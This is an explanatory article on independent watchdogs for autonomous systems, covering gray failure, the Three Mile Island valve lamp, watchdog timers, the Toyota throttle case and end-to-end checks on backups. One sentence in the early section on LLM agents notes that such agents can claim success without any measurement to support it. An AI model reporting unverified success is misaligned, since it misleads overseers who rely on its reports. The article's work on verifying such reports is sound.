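# Independent watchdogs for autonomous systems, and how the watchdogs are themselves verified

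## How a system can report that it is healthy while it is failing

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works without a person directing each step, such as a pump controller, a scheduler that moves jobs around a data center, or a software agent that runs overnight. Since nobody watches the work itself, people mostly learn how it is going from the system's own reports, such as a lit lamp, a green dashboard tile, or a message that the job is done. These reports can keep arriving normally for long periods while being wrong. Engineers therefore add a *watchdog*, a separate monitor that tests the system's reports or checks for signs that it is still running. Watchdogs also fail, and a failed one often looks the same as a working one that has found no problems.

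A *self-report* is any statement that a system makes about its own condition or results. The simplest kind is a *heartbeat*, a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals. It shows little more than that the program could still send it. In a *health check*, another program sends a request and waits for the answer. A shallow health check requires only a reply, while a deep one makes the system do some of its real work first, such as reading a record from the database it depends on. A *metric* is a number that the system publishes about itself, such as free disk space or errors per minute. A *completion message* states that a task is finished. The *ground truth* is the actual state that a report describes, such as how much space is really free on the disk. It can be known only through measurement, which can also fail.

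### From the disk to the green tile

For example, an agent might back up a company's database every night. It starts a dump program, which reads the database and writes out its contents. A second program compresses the output, and the file is saved to a disk in another building. One night, the dump program loses its connection halfway, and the file breaks off in the middle of the customer table. The operations team wants to know whether they could restore the database from that file. They couldn't, but the agent still sends the message "backup completed", and a tile on their dashboard turns green.

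The trouble can start with the measurement. The agent checks the exit status instead of reading the file back. Each program returns this number to the operating system when it ends, and zero means success. But when a Unix shell chains two programs together, by default it returns only the exit status of the last one. The dump program crashed, but the compression program compressed what it had received, ended normally and returned zero. That zero was accurate for the compression program but did not reveal the crash.

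Even if the agent's measurement is improved so that it obtains the dump program's error, its reporting code can still send the wrong message. In one common bug, the error handler writes a line to a log file that nobody reads, then lets the script run on to its last instruction, which sends "backup completed". The message then means only that the script reached its end. If that bug is fixed and the agent sends "backup failed", the network may drop the message, or a message queue may restart and deliver last night's success a second time. The display can also mislead, because a tile that shows the most recent message will stay green for the rest of the week if the agent stops running on Tuesday.

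A *failure mode* is a particular way a component goes wrong. The backup has just failed in several ways, in the measurement, the code, the channel and the display, and the team saw the same green tile each time. They could not tell these failures apart by studying the tile, because the information that distinguished them was lost before it reached the screen.

So the team adds a watchdog, a second program that reads the agent's status record every morning and raises an alarm unless it finds "completed" with last night's date. This catches the dead agent but not the broken dump, because the agent wrote "completed" after the compression program returned zero. A check's *confirmation path* is everything it depends on between the state of the world and the verdict: sensor, data, code, host, network, and the specification of what counts as a good backup. The new watchdog's path includes the agent's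 own measurement, so one wrong number makes both fail. This is a *common-cause failure*, the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. Here it results in a *miss*, a fault that the watchdog does not report. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, a report of a fault that does not exist. The team discovers a false alarm the same morning, when somebody looks at the disk, but a miss may stay hidden until the team needs the backup.

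Both the agent and its monitor may be AI models. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, running in a loop with tools such as a command line. It chooses its own next step until it declares the task finished. An LLM judge is an LLM asked to decide whether another model's work is correct or complete. LLM agents can be wrong in an additional way, by claiming success without any measurement to support the claim, but the chain from the disk to the tile is the same for them as for a forty-line script.

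### Gray failure

Watchdog timers are circuits that restart a processor when a regular signal, called a heartbeat, fails to arrive. They can easily catch a dead agent because its heartbeat stops. A system that keeps sending its heartbeat while failing its users is much harder to catch. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines this condition, drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

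Practitioners had used the term "gray failure" loosely, for slowness, intermittent errors or lost capacity. Huang and colleagues define it by which parties detect the problem. Their model has a *system*, which provides a service, and *applications*, which use it. An application may be a website, a human operator or another system. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a *reactor* acts on that information, for instance by rebooting a machine or rerouting traffic. The applications also observe the system by using it, for example when a query takes too long or a write returns an error. A gray failure exists when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The applications' and observer's findings can combine in four ways, which Huang and Li (2024), in a later talk also titled *Gray Failure*,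 labeled roughly as follows.

| | All applications find the system healthy | At least one application finds it failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | Healthy, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it failing** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash |

A crash may do more damage than a gray failure in the first minute, but the observer detects it and repair begins. In a gray failure, users are already experiencing an outage while the reactor does nothing, because all the readings it relies on are normal. Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on their own experience at a single provider and give no count, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than of how common it is.

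A process can keep sending heartbeats while the module that handles its requests is stuck. An error handler that relies on heartbeats will then treat the process as healthy, even though clients get no answers. Huang and Li describe a real instance in ZooKeeper, software that keeps small shared records for other programs on a group of servers. One server acts as leader, and the others elect a new leader if its heartbeats stop. A brief network problem left the leader's request processor stuck while writing out a record, but the leader kept sending heartbeats and answered "imok" to the standard health query, "ruok". The other servers therefore did not elect a new leader, and the clients' requests hung. The heartbeat and the shallow health check were correct about what they tested, but neither tested whether the leader could process requests. A deep check that tried to create a record would have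 hung as the clients' requests did.

Sending the heartbeat from closer to the work helps only if the heartbeat also uses the same path as the work. In another of the Azure cases, a driver bug cut off virtual machines (software computers that share one physical host) from the outside network. The manager responsible for them received their heartbeats through an agent on the host, which communicated with each machine locally and never used the broken network. Counters inside one affected machine showed its network traffic dropping off soon after Azure had moved it to another host. Over the same period, the manager recorded the machine as healthy apart from a few interruptions, each caused by a user rebooting it. Azure began to repair such machines only after a user complained.

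Wrong self-reports can also lead a system to damage itself. An Azure storage server was running out of space, but a bug in the code that reported its resources hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending it data to write. The server crashed and rebooted. The reboot made it look healthy again without freeing any space, so the manager sent more data and the server crashed again. After repeated crashes, a failure detector classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. That put more load on the remaining servers, and some of them failed the same way, leading to a cascading failure. The machines that used the storage had logged a rise in read and write errors well before the storage service registered a problem.

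Why the definition says "at least one application" becomes clear from a network case. Routing protocols steer around a dead switch, but usually not around one that drops a packet now and then. Suppose that a data center has *n* interchangeable core switches, and that one request has to reach *m* servers, each by a switch picked at random. The probability that the request crosses the faulty switch is then

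1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

If one of four switches is faulty, a request to a single server passes through it 25 percent of the time. A request to twenty servers does so 99.7 percent of the time, and has to wait for nearly all twenty answers. The same network can therefore work well for one application and badly for another, and a monitor that contacts one server at a time will keep reporting that the network is healthy. Huang and colleagues do not think a provider can fully close this gap, because it cannot track how every customer uses its cloud. They recommend approximations, such as probes that measure delay between servers, but warn that too much probing burdens a system that is already struggling.

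The broken backup doesn't fit the model neatly, because nobody uses a backup until something else has gone wrong. For months no application finds it failing, so strictly it belongs in the top left-hand cell, with the healthy systems and the faults that do not matter yet. It becomes a gray failure on the day of the restore. In the cloud cases, a user eventually complained. When work has no regular user, someone has to test it deliberately by using it as a user would.

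### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, several water pumps stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours.

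The control room had an indicator lamp for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in *The Need For Change* (1979) that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut. They also believed the cooling circuit was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission judged that full injection would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open.

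The plant's staff had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open about a year earlier. They recognized that operators needed to know whether the valve was closed, but the lamp they installed did not show the valve's actual position.

Other instruments might have shown the operators that the lamp was misleading. A leaking valve heats the pipe behind it, and the plant's procedures required operators to close a second valve, the block valve, whenever that pipe went above 130°F. But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks and nobody had closed the block valve, so a hot pipe no longer seemed to signal anything new. No instrument showed the level of coolant in the core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling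 circuit, with the relief valve at its top. That level was high, so they assumed that water covered the core. Eighteen months earlier, in an incident at the Davis-Besse plant, the pressurizer level had also risen while the relief valve was open. The lamp and the level gauge therefore seemed to confirm each other, though neither measured what the operators thought it did.

The later links in the chain also failed. More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The lamp was only one factor in the accident. The President's Commission wrote that it "contributed to the confusion", but gave great weight to poor training, confusing procedures and warnings that the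 manufacturer and the regulator had ignored.

The lamp shows the difference between reporting a command and reporting a state more clearly than any cloud incident does. A report of a command records what the controller told the valve to do, while a report of a state records where the valve is, so only the second can reveal that the valve has stuck. Designers presumably rely on commands because the signal is already in the control cabinet and nobody has to fit a sensor to a hot pipe. The substitution is hard to spot in ordinary use, because command and state agree as long as the valve works, and years of correct readings don't reveal which of the two the lamp displays. Similarly, the backup agent whose script sends "backup completed" from its last line reports only that it gave the commands, though on most nights the backup has also succeeded.

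After the accident, the NRC called in *Task II.D* for all operating plants and all applicants for operating licenses to have relief and safety valve position indication in the control room. EPRI, the American electric utilities' research institute, cited the unclear valve indication at Three Mile Island when it presented its tests of acoustic sensors, which work like microphones on the outside of a valve or the piping nearby. The engineers fitted sensors to six types of valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, the summary of these tests, reports noise levels 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut, depending on the type. Because the sensor responds to the steam and not to the closing signal, it still picks up the noise if the signal is sent but the valve stays open.

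The first requirement for a check on a system's self-report is that it determine the system's state independently of that report. The morning program that reads the agent's status record fails this requirement, and so does a heartbeat relayed over a connection that the users do not have. Deciding how independent the check must be is harder, because an acoustic sensor and a lamp may still share a power supply, and two backup checks may share a mistaken idea of what a complete database contains.

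The second requirement is that someone test the check itself, because position indicators can also be wrong. In 1985 the NRC had plants' event reports searched for valves that showed open when closed or closed when open, and concluded that such errors were infrequent. This is only partly reassuring, because plants can report only the errors someone notices, and nobody has a reason to notice a wrong indicator on a valve that has never stuck. At Three Mile Island the relief valve was not classified as "safety-related", so the utility's quality assurance program did not cover it. One test with the closing signal sent and the valve held open would have shown whether the lamp indicated the valve's position or only the signal. The equivalent test for the backup is to stop the dump program halfway through, at a quiet time, and see whether the alarm goes off.

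## Watchdog timers and what they can detect

The simplest watchdog is a counter, in a circuit beside the processor or on the same chip. When the machine starts, the program loads the counter with a number, say 1,000, and the circuit subtracts one every millisecond. While the program is working, it keeps writing 1,000 back before the count reaches zero, which engineers call "kicking" the watchdog. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero within a second and the circuit sends a reset signal to the processor, which restarts the program from its first instruction. In a machine that can hurt someone, the same signal can also force a safe state, for instance by closing a valve or cutting the power to a motor.

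A watchdog timer treats silence as the alarm because a broken program can't be relied on to send one. A failure message needs both working code and a working channel, and either may be what failed, which is how the backup agent's "backup failed" could be lost in the network. With a timer, losing the signal triggers the alarm. The designer also doesn't have to foresee the fault, since the timer expires whether the program was stopped by a bug, a flipped bit in memory or a dip in the supply voltage. However, the restart doesn't reveal what went wrong, and a healthy program that is merely late gets restarted too.

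Some designers have the timer trigger an interrupt routine that saves debugging information before the restart. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, advises against this because the routine has to run on a processor in an unknown state. He recommends an immediate hardware reset of the processor and every device attached to it. He once saw a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays leave its safe state after its program crashed. The watchdog had closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source, but the crashed program was still executing code, and the shutter opened again while the company's vice president of engineering had his head in the path of the beam.

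### Clementine

The American spacecraft Clementine carried a watchdog timer, but its builders left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. Clementine launched in January 1994, mapped the Moon for two months and then set out for the asteroid Geographos. On May 7 its processor had a floating-point exception, a kind of arithmetic error that it had handled some 3,000 times before. This time the data reaching Earth became meaningless and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset restored the processor, but by then the thrusters had burned nearly all the fuel and set the craft spinning at 80 revolutions per minute, which ended the mission to Geographos.

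The designers had worried about runaway thrusters and written a timeout to shut them off. The timeout was part of the software that hung, so it stopped working too. This was an early and serious common-cause failure. The commands from the ground probably failed for a similar reason, since a software reset needs some working software to carry it out.

Ganssle blames the loss on a few missing lines of watchdog code. This explanation is probably right, but not certain. The hardware reset did revive the processor, and a timer would have sent the same signal much sooner if the runaway program had stopped reloading it. The software team later wished they had used the timer, but they also thought a simple one might have missed this failure. Controllers had needed about 16 hardware resets earlier in the flight, which gave the team some warning.

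### What each kind of timer adds

A crashed program often jumps to a random place in memory and keeps executing whatever is there. Most refinements to the basic timer exist to catch this runaway code or to protect the timer from it.

An *internal* timer, on the processor chip, catches a program that halts or gets stuck in a loop that doesn't reload the timer. Runaway code can switch the timer off by overwriting its settings, so some chips accept those settings only once after startup. Others require two different values in succession to reload the timer, commonly 55 and then AA in hexadecimal, so that a single stray write is not enough. Ganssle points out that memory tests often write the same pair of values, so a runaway memory test could keep reloading such a timer.

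An *external* timer, on its own chip, can also detect cases where the program has disabled the internal timer or the processor is physically broken. It can't repair a broken processor, but it can still operate the interlocks that make the machinery safe. A small second processor can serve as the external timer and costs about fifty cents.

A watchdog timer with a *separate clock* can also detect a failure of the processor's clock. Processors step through their instructions in time with an oscillating crystal, and most internal timers count the pulses of that same crystal. If a solder joint on the crystal cracks, the program and the counter both stop, so the counter never reaches zero and the watchdog never triggers. A timer with its own oscillator would keep counting down and trigger normally.

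A *windowed* timer also detects code that runs too fast. A crashed program may get stuck in a short loop that contains the reload instruction, and a plain timer accepts reloads however often they come. A windowed timer treats a reload that comes too early as a fault. In one mode of a Freescale processor, the program must reload the timer in the last quarter of the period. If the period is 100 milliseconds, a reload at 80 milliseconds is accepted, but one at 40 causes a restart.

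Programmers can check the order of events without new hardware. Ganssle sets a variable to 5555 at the top of the program's main loop, adds 1111 at one checkpoint and 2222 at a later one, and reloads the timer only if the result is 8888. If the code skips a checkpoint or enters the loop partway through, the total is different, so the timer runs out.

A *question-and-answer* watchdog tests the processor most thoroughly. The external chip sends a number, and the program has to return the right answer within a set time. A stuck loop that repeats one reply fails at the next question. A processor that keeps good time but calculates wrongly may also fail, depending on how the program produces the answer. If the program looks the answer up in a stored table, a right answer proves little more than that it can read the table, but if it works the answer out through a series of test calculations, a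 fault in the circuits they use will change the result. With either method, the program can answer correctly and still contain a mistake in the calculations that control the machine.

### A check-in by every task

Most control programs consist of several *tasks*, separate pieces of code that take turns on one processor. One task may read a sensor and another may update a display. Any task can stop while the others keep running, which engineers call task death, so the designer has to decide which piece of code reloads the timer.

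Two easy places to put the watchdog reload are bad choices. One is a timer interrupt, a short routine that a hardware clock forces the processor to run at fixed intervals. This routine keeps running even when every task has stopped, so the watchdog misses the failure. The other is the lowest-priority task, which runs only when the others have nothing to do. Programmers put the reload there on the theory that if this task runs, all the others must have run too. This placement detects an overloaded processor but not a higher-priority task that has stopped, because that failure leaves the lowest-priority task more time to run.

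The better method makes the reload depend on every task. In the version that Ganssle describes, each task has a counter, and a separate watchdog task is the only code allowed to touch the timer:

```
each task, every time it runs:
    count[task] = count[task] + 1

the watchdog task, at a fixed interval:
    for each task:
        if count[task] < minimum[task] or count[task] > maximum[task]:
            halt, and let the timer run out
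    set every count to 0
    reload the timer
```

If the watchdog task checks once a second, a task that runs every 50 milliseconds should show a count of about 20. A count of 3 means the task has stalled, and a count of 400 means something is calling it far too often. Resetting the counts to zero also protects against runaway code, because code that jumps to the start of the checking routine right after a proper check reads zeros and halts.

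Limits are harder to set for tasks that respond to irregular events, such as messages from another computer. Ganssle proposes a test mode that records the lowest and highest count of each task while the full test suite runs, for a day or a week if necessary. Engineers then add some margin by hand. They have to review the numbers critically, because the test mode will record a faulty task's counts as normal. For tasks that run only once an hour, the designer either sets a separate, longer limit or leaves them out.

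### Choosing the timeout

A watchdog's timeout must be long enough to avoid restarting healthy processors but short enough to restart a faulty one before the machine does damage. Suppose a machine can go without control for 500 milliseconds (ms) before it breaks something. Its processor takes 94 ms to restart, the figure NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* gives for the main engine processor of a 2005 Toyota Camry. The slowest task runs every 20 ms. The watchdog task checks each task's run count every 100 ms but can be up to 20 ms late, so two checks can be 80 to 120 ms apart. When healthy, the slowest task runs four to six times between checks, so four and six become the limits for its count.

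The timeout must be longer than the longest gap between reloads in normal operation. That gap is 120 ms, so if the timer can expire up to 10 percent early, the nominal timeout must be more than 120 / 0.9, or about 133 ms.

The upper bound on the timeout is set by the worst moment for a task to stop. The task can make its fourth run as little as 60 ms after a check and then stop permanently. If the next check comes late, at 120 ms, it finds four runs, which is within the limits, and the timer is reloaded 60 ms after the task stopped. The full timeout must then elapse before the restart, so the timer must expire within 500 − 60 − 94 = 346 ms. Since it may be 10 percent late, the nominal timeout must be less than 346 / 1.1, or about 314 ms.

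A setting of 200 ms leaves margin above and below, and restores control of the machine within 60 + 220 + 94 = 374 ms in the worst case. A setting of one second, chosen to avoid nuisance restarts, would act too late even if the timer worked perfectly.

### The Toyota throttle case

In October 2013, the jury in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, had to consider, among other things, which tasks a watchdog timer covered. The car's main processor reads the accelerator pedal and commands a motor that opens the throttle, and a second processor, the monitor chip, runs some checks on the first. The plaintiffs argued that the software had held the throttle open, and Toyota blamed the driver. Two software experts testified for the plaintiffs. Michael Barr's team had spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code, while Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University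 had not seen the code itself. Their account is one side's testimony, and Toyota disputed that the system was defective.

The main processor ran 24 tasks. One, called "Task X" at the trial, calculated the throttle angle and contained most of the fail-safes. Barr said in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the jury, that one flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task for good. If Task X died, another task would keep driving the throttle motor to the last commanded angle, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The watchdog would not react, because a timer interrupt reloaded it. Koopman (2014) writes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, the one that ran every millisecond. The software also checked for processor overload, but a dead task reduces the load. According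 to Barr, a real overload could last up to 1.5 seconds before triggering any response, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels 132 feet in that time.

Barr's slides also list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died, based on vehicle tests and the code. The watchdog caught one. Four deaths stalled the engine in other ways, and another four led to a stall or a power cut only if the driver then moved a pedal. The remaining 15 went undetected in at least one test.

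Task X was among the tasks whose death could go undetected until the driver acted. The monitor chip ran a "brake echo check", which compared the state of the brake pedal with the state the main processor reported. With Task X dead the two would disagree, but only after the pedal had changed state. If the driver was already braking when the car began to accelerate, they would have had to lift their foot completely off the pedal to trigger the check. In one test that began with the brake lightly pressed, no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records Koopman's broader criticism that the two chips were not properly isolated from each other and received their sensor readings through one shared converter.

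NASA's engineers had studied the same car model in 2010, at the request of the highway safety regulator, and found no such failure. They searched models of the throttle software for sequences of events that could open the throttle. The problems they found needed unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended acceleration at high speed. A NASA engineer quoted by Automotive Fleet said only that NASA had found no evidence of one. The engineer's wording fits the investigation better, because NASA did not analyze the monitor chip's software, and both of the plaintiffs' experts said NASA had credited the 2005 car with error-correcting memory that the car did not have.

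NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C* places the watchdog reload in the lowest-priority task, while Barr places it in a timer interrupt. Barr lists the death of the "idle task" as undetected. If that was the lowest-priority task, as its name suggests, the result supports his version. The disagreement doesn't matter for Task X, because the reloading would have continued after that task died in either case.

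It is much less clear whether this caused the crash. According to one published objection, Task X would normally have commanded an idling throttle before the driver's foot reached the brake, because it recalculated the throttle angle every 8 ms and moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes far longer. If the task died after that command, the throttle would have stayed at idle. If it died earlier, with the foot still on the accelerator, pressing the brake would have triggered the echo check, which worked as designed in the tests discussed at the trial. Barr held that a single memory corruption could both kill the task and change the throttle command, which would answer the first half of this argument. But he could not say with certainty which defect had affected this car, only that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not.

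The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. An American civil jury usually has to find only that a claim is more likely than not, so the verdict doesn't establish what the software did on the day of the crash. The evidence against the watchdog is stronger because it rests on the design and on tests that others could repeat.

Evidence from the car could not settle the question. A restart took about a tenth of a second, too short for a driver to notice, and NASA found that the event recorders did not log it. Ganssle describes another product whose owners complained that it was getting slow. Its processor was crashing up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog kept restarting it without alerting the user. A warning light or a stored count of restarts would have revealed the problem during development.

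### Code that runs and results that are wrong

All of these timers test whether code is running, and the better ones also test whether it runs at the right times and in the right order, but none of them checks the code's output. Ganssle says that no watchdog detects a program working with corrupted data, unless the data is so bad that it disturbs the program's timing or sequence. One of his readers had a kitchen exhaust fan whose lights flashed at random and whose three speed buttons all gave high speed, until he switched it off and on at the circuit breaker. Nobody outside the company knows whether the fan had a watchdog timer, but one would have had little to detect, since the program was evidently still responding to the buttons.

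Even with the best timer described here, the nightly backup agent could still send a false "backup completed". Suppose it must check in after the dump, the compression and the copy to the other building, each within a time window. If the dump program loses its connection halfway, the dump may end early enough to fall outside the window, and the timer will catch it. If the connection drops near the end, or if the agent dumps last year's test database of about the same size, every stage finishes in order and on time, and someone has to open the file to find the fault.

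## Checking the result against the world

A monitor that opens the backup file doesn't have to rely on the agent's report about it. Monitors can get such direct evidence by reading back what the system changed, using the system as a customer would, comparing its results with records or instruments the system doesn't control, or checking its answer with a different calculation. Most of these checks require far more resources than receiving a heartbeat, and all of them miss some faults.

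### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered how to move a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits the file into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where other software reassembles the file and a second program writes it to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues listed five threats. The disk on A may return wrong data, the software on either machine may miscopy something, and a processor or memory chip may have a momentary error. The network may lose, change or duplicate a packet, and either machine may crash partway through.

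Saltzer and colleagues proposed checking the transfer once, at the end, instead of strengthening every step with duplicate copies and retries. They objected that strengthening every step requires correct programs throughout, including some that the designer didn't write, and that doing everything three times is wasteful when faults are rare. Their check uses a *checksum*, a short number calculated from all the file's bytes, which will almost certainly differ if any of them changes. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, calculates the checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, the transfer starts over.

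Making the network perfectly reliable would remove one of the five threats, but the program would still need its final check against the other four. According to the *end-to-end argument*, only the application at the two ends has the information needed to guarantee the result, so extra reliability in between can improve performance but can't replace the final check. The improvement can be large. If a network loses one message in a hundred and nothing at a lower level resends lost messages, a file of 1,000 messages arrives whole about once in 23,000 attempts.

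A faulty gateway at M.I.T., a computer that joined two local networks, corrupted programmers' files even though the networks checked every packet with a checksum on each hop. The programmers had assumed that these checks kept their files safe, but the data had no protection inside the gateway. About once in every million bytes, the machine swapped two neighboring bytes while copying data from one part of its memory to another. It presumably calculated the next hop's checksum after the swap, so each hop looked correct. The source files of an operating system passed through the gateway many times, and the owners of the damaged files had to compare them by hand with old listings.

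Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to delivery receipts. The ARPANET, an early computer network, returned a receipt for every message it delivered, but these were of little use to applications because the receiving program can fail to act on a message that has arrived. The sender needs the receiving application to confirm that it acted. For a watchdog, though, that confirmation is another self-report, like "backup completed". The file transfer provides better evidence, because B can hardly return the right checksum without having the right bytes.

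Where B gets those bytes also matters, because operating systems usually keep recently written data in memory for a while. A program that reads a file right after it is written may receive the copy in memory, even if the disk later fails to store the data. A monitor can avoid this by bypassing that copy, or by waiting and reading the file from another machine.

### Five checks on a backup

The team can arrange the checks on its nightly backup as a ladder, with the cheapest at the bottom.

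| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The exit code is zero | The compression program runs out of disk space | The dump program crashes, but the compression program ends normally |
| A file with last night's date exists in the other building | The copy never arrived | The file breaks off in the middle of the customer table |
| The file's checksum matches the one taken before the copy | Some bytes changed on the way or on the disk | The file was already broken when the agent took the first checksum |
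| The file restores on another machine | The file breaks off mid-table, or needs a key that only the original server has | The agent dumped last year's test database |
| Queries on the restored data return the expected answers | The data are old, or a table is missing | Nobody queries the damaged table, or the live database was already wrong |

The broken dump from the running example passes the first three checks. A matching checksum can be especially misleading because it shows only that the copy equals the file the agent started with. In Saltzer and colleagues' example, the file on A was what had to be preserved, so comparing checksums covered the whole path. Here the path runs from the live database to a database that people can use after a disaster, and the checksum covers only the last stretch.

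The restore has to run on another machine because the original server may supply something the file lacks, such as an encryption key or a plug-in, which would also be lost in a fire. A completed restore still doesn't prove that the file was whole. If the connection dropped exactly between two tables during the backup, the restore program may load a database with tables missing and report no error.

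Queries can find the missing table. The monitor might count the customers in the live database when the dump starts and expect the same number in the restored copy, allowing for any who signed up during the dump. It might also look for an order placed just before the dump began, which last year's test database would not contain. But if an employee deleted 10,000 customers by mistake that afternoon, both counts would be 10,000 too low. To catch that, the monitor needs a source of information other than the database.

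### Synthetic transactions

A *synthetic transaction* is a made-up request that a monitor submits the way a real customer would and follows to its end. In an online shop, the monitor might order a test product, look for the order on the warehouse's list and then cancel it. This tests every part of the system the request passes through, including parts no one thought to monitor separately. A weekly test restore checks the backup in the same way. In their 2024 talk on Azure, Huang and colleagues described running synthetic workloads alongside a channel for customers to report faults affecting them. The monitoring system then compares both with failures on the physical hosts.

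Synthetic requests have a weakness because they are usually the same every time. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*. They reproduced 20 real failures in which four widely used distributed systems gave wrong results or lost data without any error message. Among several detection methods, they tried running 291 of the developers' own tests continuously against the live systems. The tests caught one of the 20 failures. On systems with no failure, they raised a false alarm in 47.4 percent of runs on average, mostly because a live system differs from the setup the developers wrote the tests for. Filtering out unsuitable tests lowered that rate.

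One failure in ZooKeeper, the coordination software whose leader got stuck in an earlier example, shows why the tests missed so much. ZooKeeper's temporary records should disappear when the client that created them disconnects, but a rare timing bug left some behind. The developers' test for this always created a record called "/stest", so running it against the live system would have revealed the bug only if that record had been affected. A monitor that varies the customer, size and route of its requests has a better chance of finding such a bug, but it still tests only what happens to its own requests.

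### Two separately kept records

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same events that different people or systems keep for their own purposes. The shop's database records payments, and the card processor keeps its own list of what it has paid out. The monitor matches the entries by transaction number, then lists those that appear in only one record or have different amounts. If it does this with the restored database, it can find payments that had already vanished from the live one. At M.I.T., the old listings served the same purpose.

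Comparing totals takes less work than comparing individual payments, but it misses errors that cancel out. If the database loses one $50 payment and records another $50 payment twice, the total is still right. A payment made just before midnight may also appear under Monday in one record and Tuesday in the other, so the monitor has to allow a day or so for entries to match. A missing payment goes unnoticed for that long. If the finance department exports its list from the shop's database every evening, the comparison only checks whether the export works.

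### Second sensors and physical models

A second sensor can measure a machine's physical effects without using the controller's signals, as the acoustic sensors on relief valves do. It should preferably work on a different physical principle from the first sensor, because dirt or heat that makes one gauge misread will probably do the same to an identical gauge beside it.

If no second sensor can measure the same quantity, a physical model may predict it from other measurements. Suppose a tank's flow meters show 300 liters of water entering each minute and 280 leaving, and the tank's floor covers four square meters. The extra 20 liters should raise the water level by 5 millimeters a minute. If the level gauge shows no change for ten minutes, either the tank leaks or at least one of the three instruments is wrong, and engineers can't determine which from the model alone.

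Instrument errors also affect the model's results. If each flow meter can be off by 1 percent, the calculated difference can be off by 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 liters a minute, and an alarm set below that can go off when nothing is wrong. With the alarm set at 5.8, a leak of 5 liters a minute could drain 7,200 liters a day without triggering it.

The backup team can build a similar model from file sizes. If last night's file was 200 gigabytes and the database normally grows by less than one gigabyte a day, a 140-gigabyte file tonight is almost certainly broken. But the team would not notice a missing 50-megabyte customer table this way, because the file size normally varies by more than that.

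### Checking an answer with less work than finding it

When a system's output is a calculation, the obvious check is to repeat it, but that doubles the computation and may repeat the error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) recounts that Google traced wrong results that triggered no warning to manufacturing defects in processor cores, and that Meta found the same kind of corruption across its servers. Error-correcting memory doesn't help if the fault occurs while the processor is calculating.

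For some problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers). Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, credits his check with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, which make their answers easy to check.

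Suppose a computer has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returned *C* as the product. The ordinary method needs about *n*³ multiplications. To check *C*, the monitor generates a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, each equally likely. It then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result to get *A*(*Br*), and separately calculates *Cr*. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a single column, which takes about *n*² multiplications. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, *C* is wrong.

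A wrong *C* can pass by luck, but the probability is at most one half. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry that is not zero, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then

*d* · *r*ⱼ + (a sum that depends only on the other coin tosses).

Once the other tosses are fixed, so is the sum in brackets. Since *d* is not zero, the whole expression can be zero for at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ, 0 and 1, so each round detects the error with probability at least one half. With fresh coin tosses in every round, *k* rounds miss a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that is 1 in 1,048,576. If *n* is 10,000, those 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while repeating the calculation takes a trillion.

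Spot checks would be far less effective. If one of the 100 million entries in a matrix of this size is wrong, recalculating 20 entries at random would find it about once in 5 million attempts. Freivalds' check does better because each round combines all the entries, so one wrong entry changes the result for at least half of the possible columns *r*.

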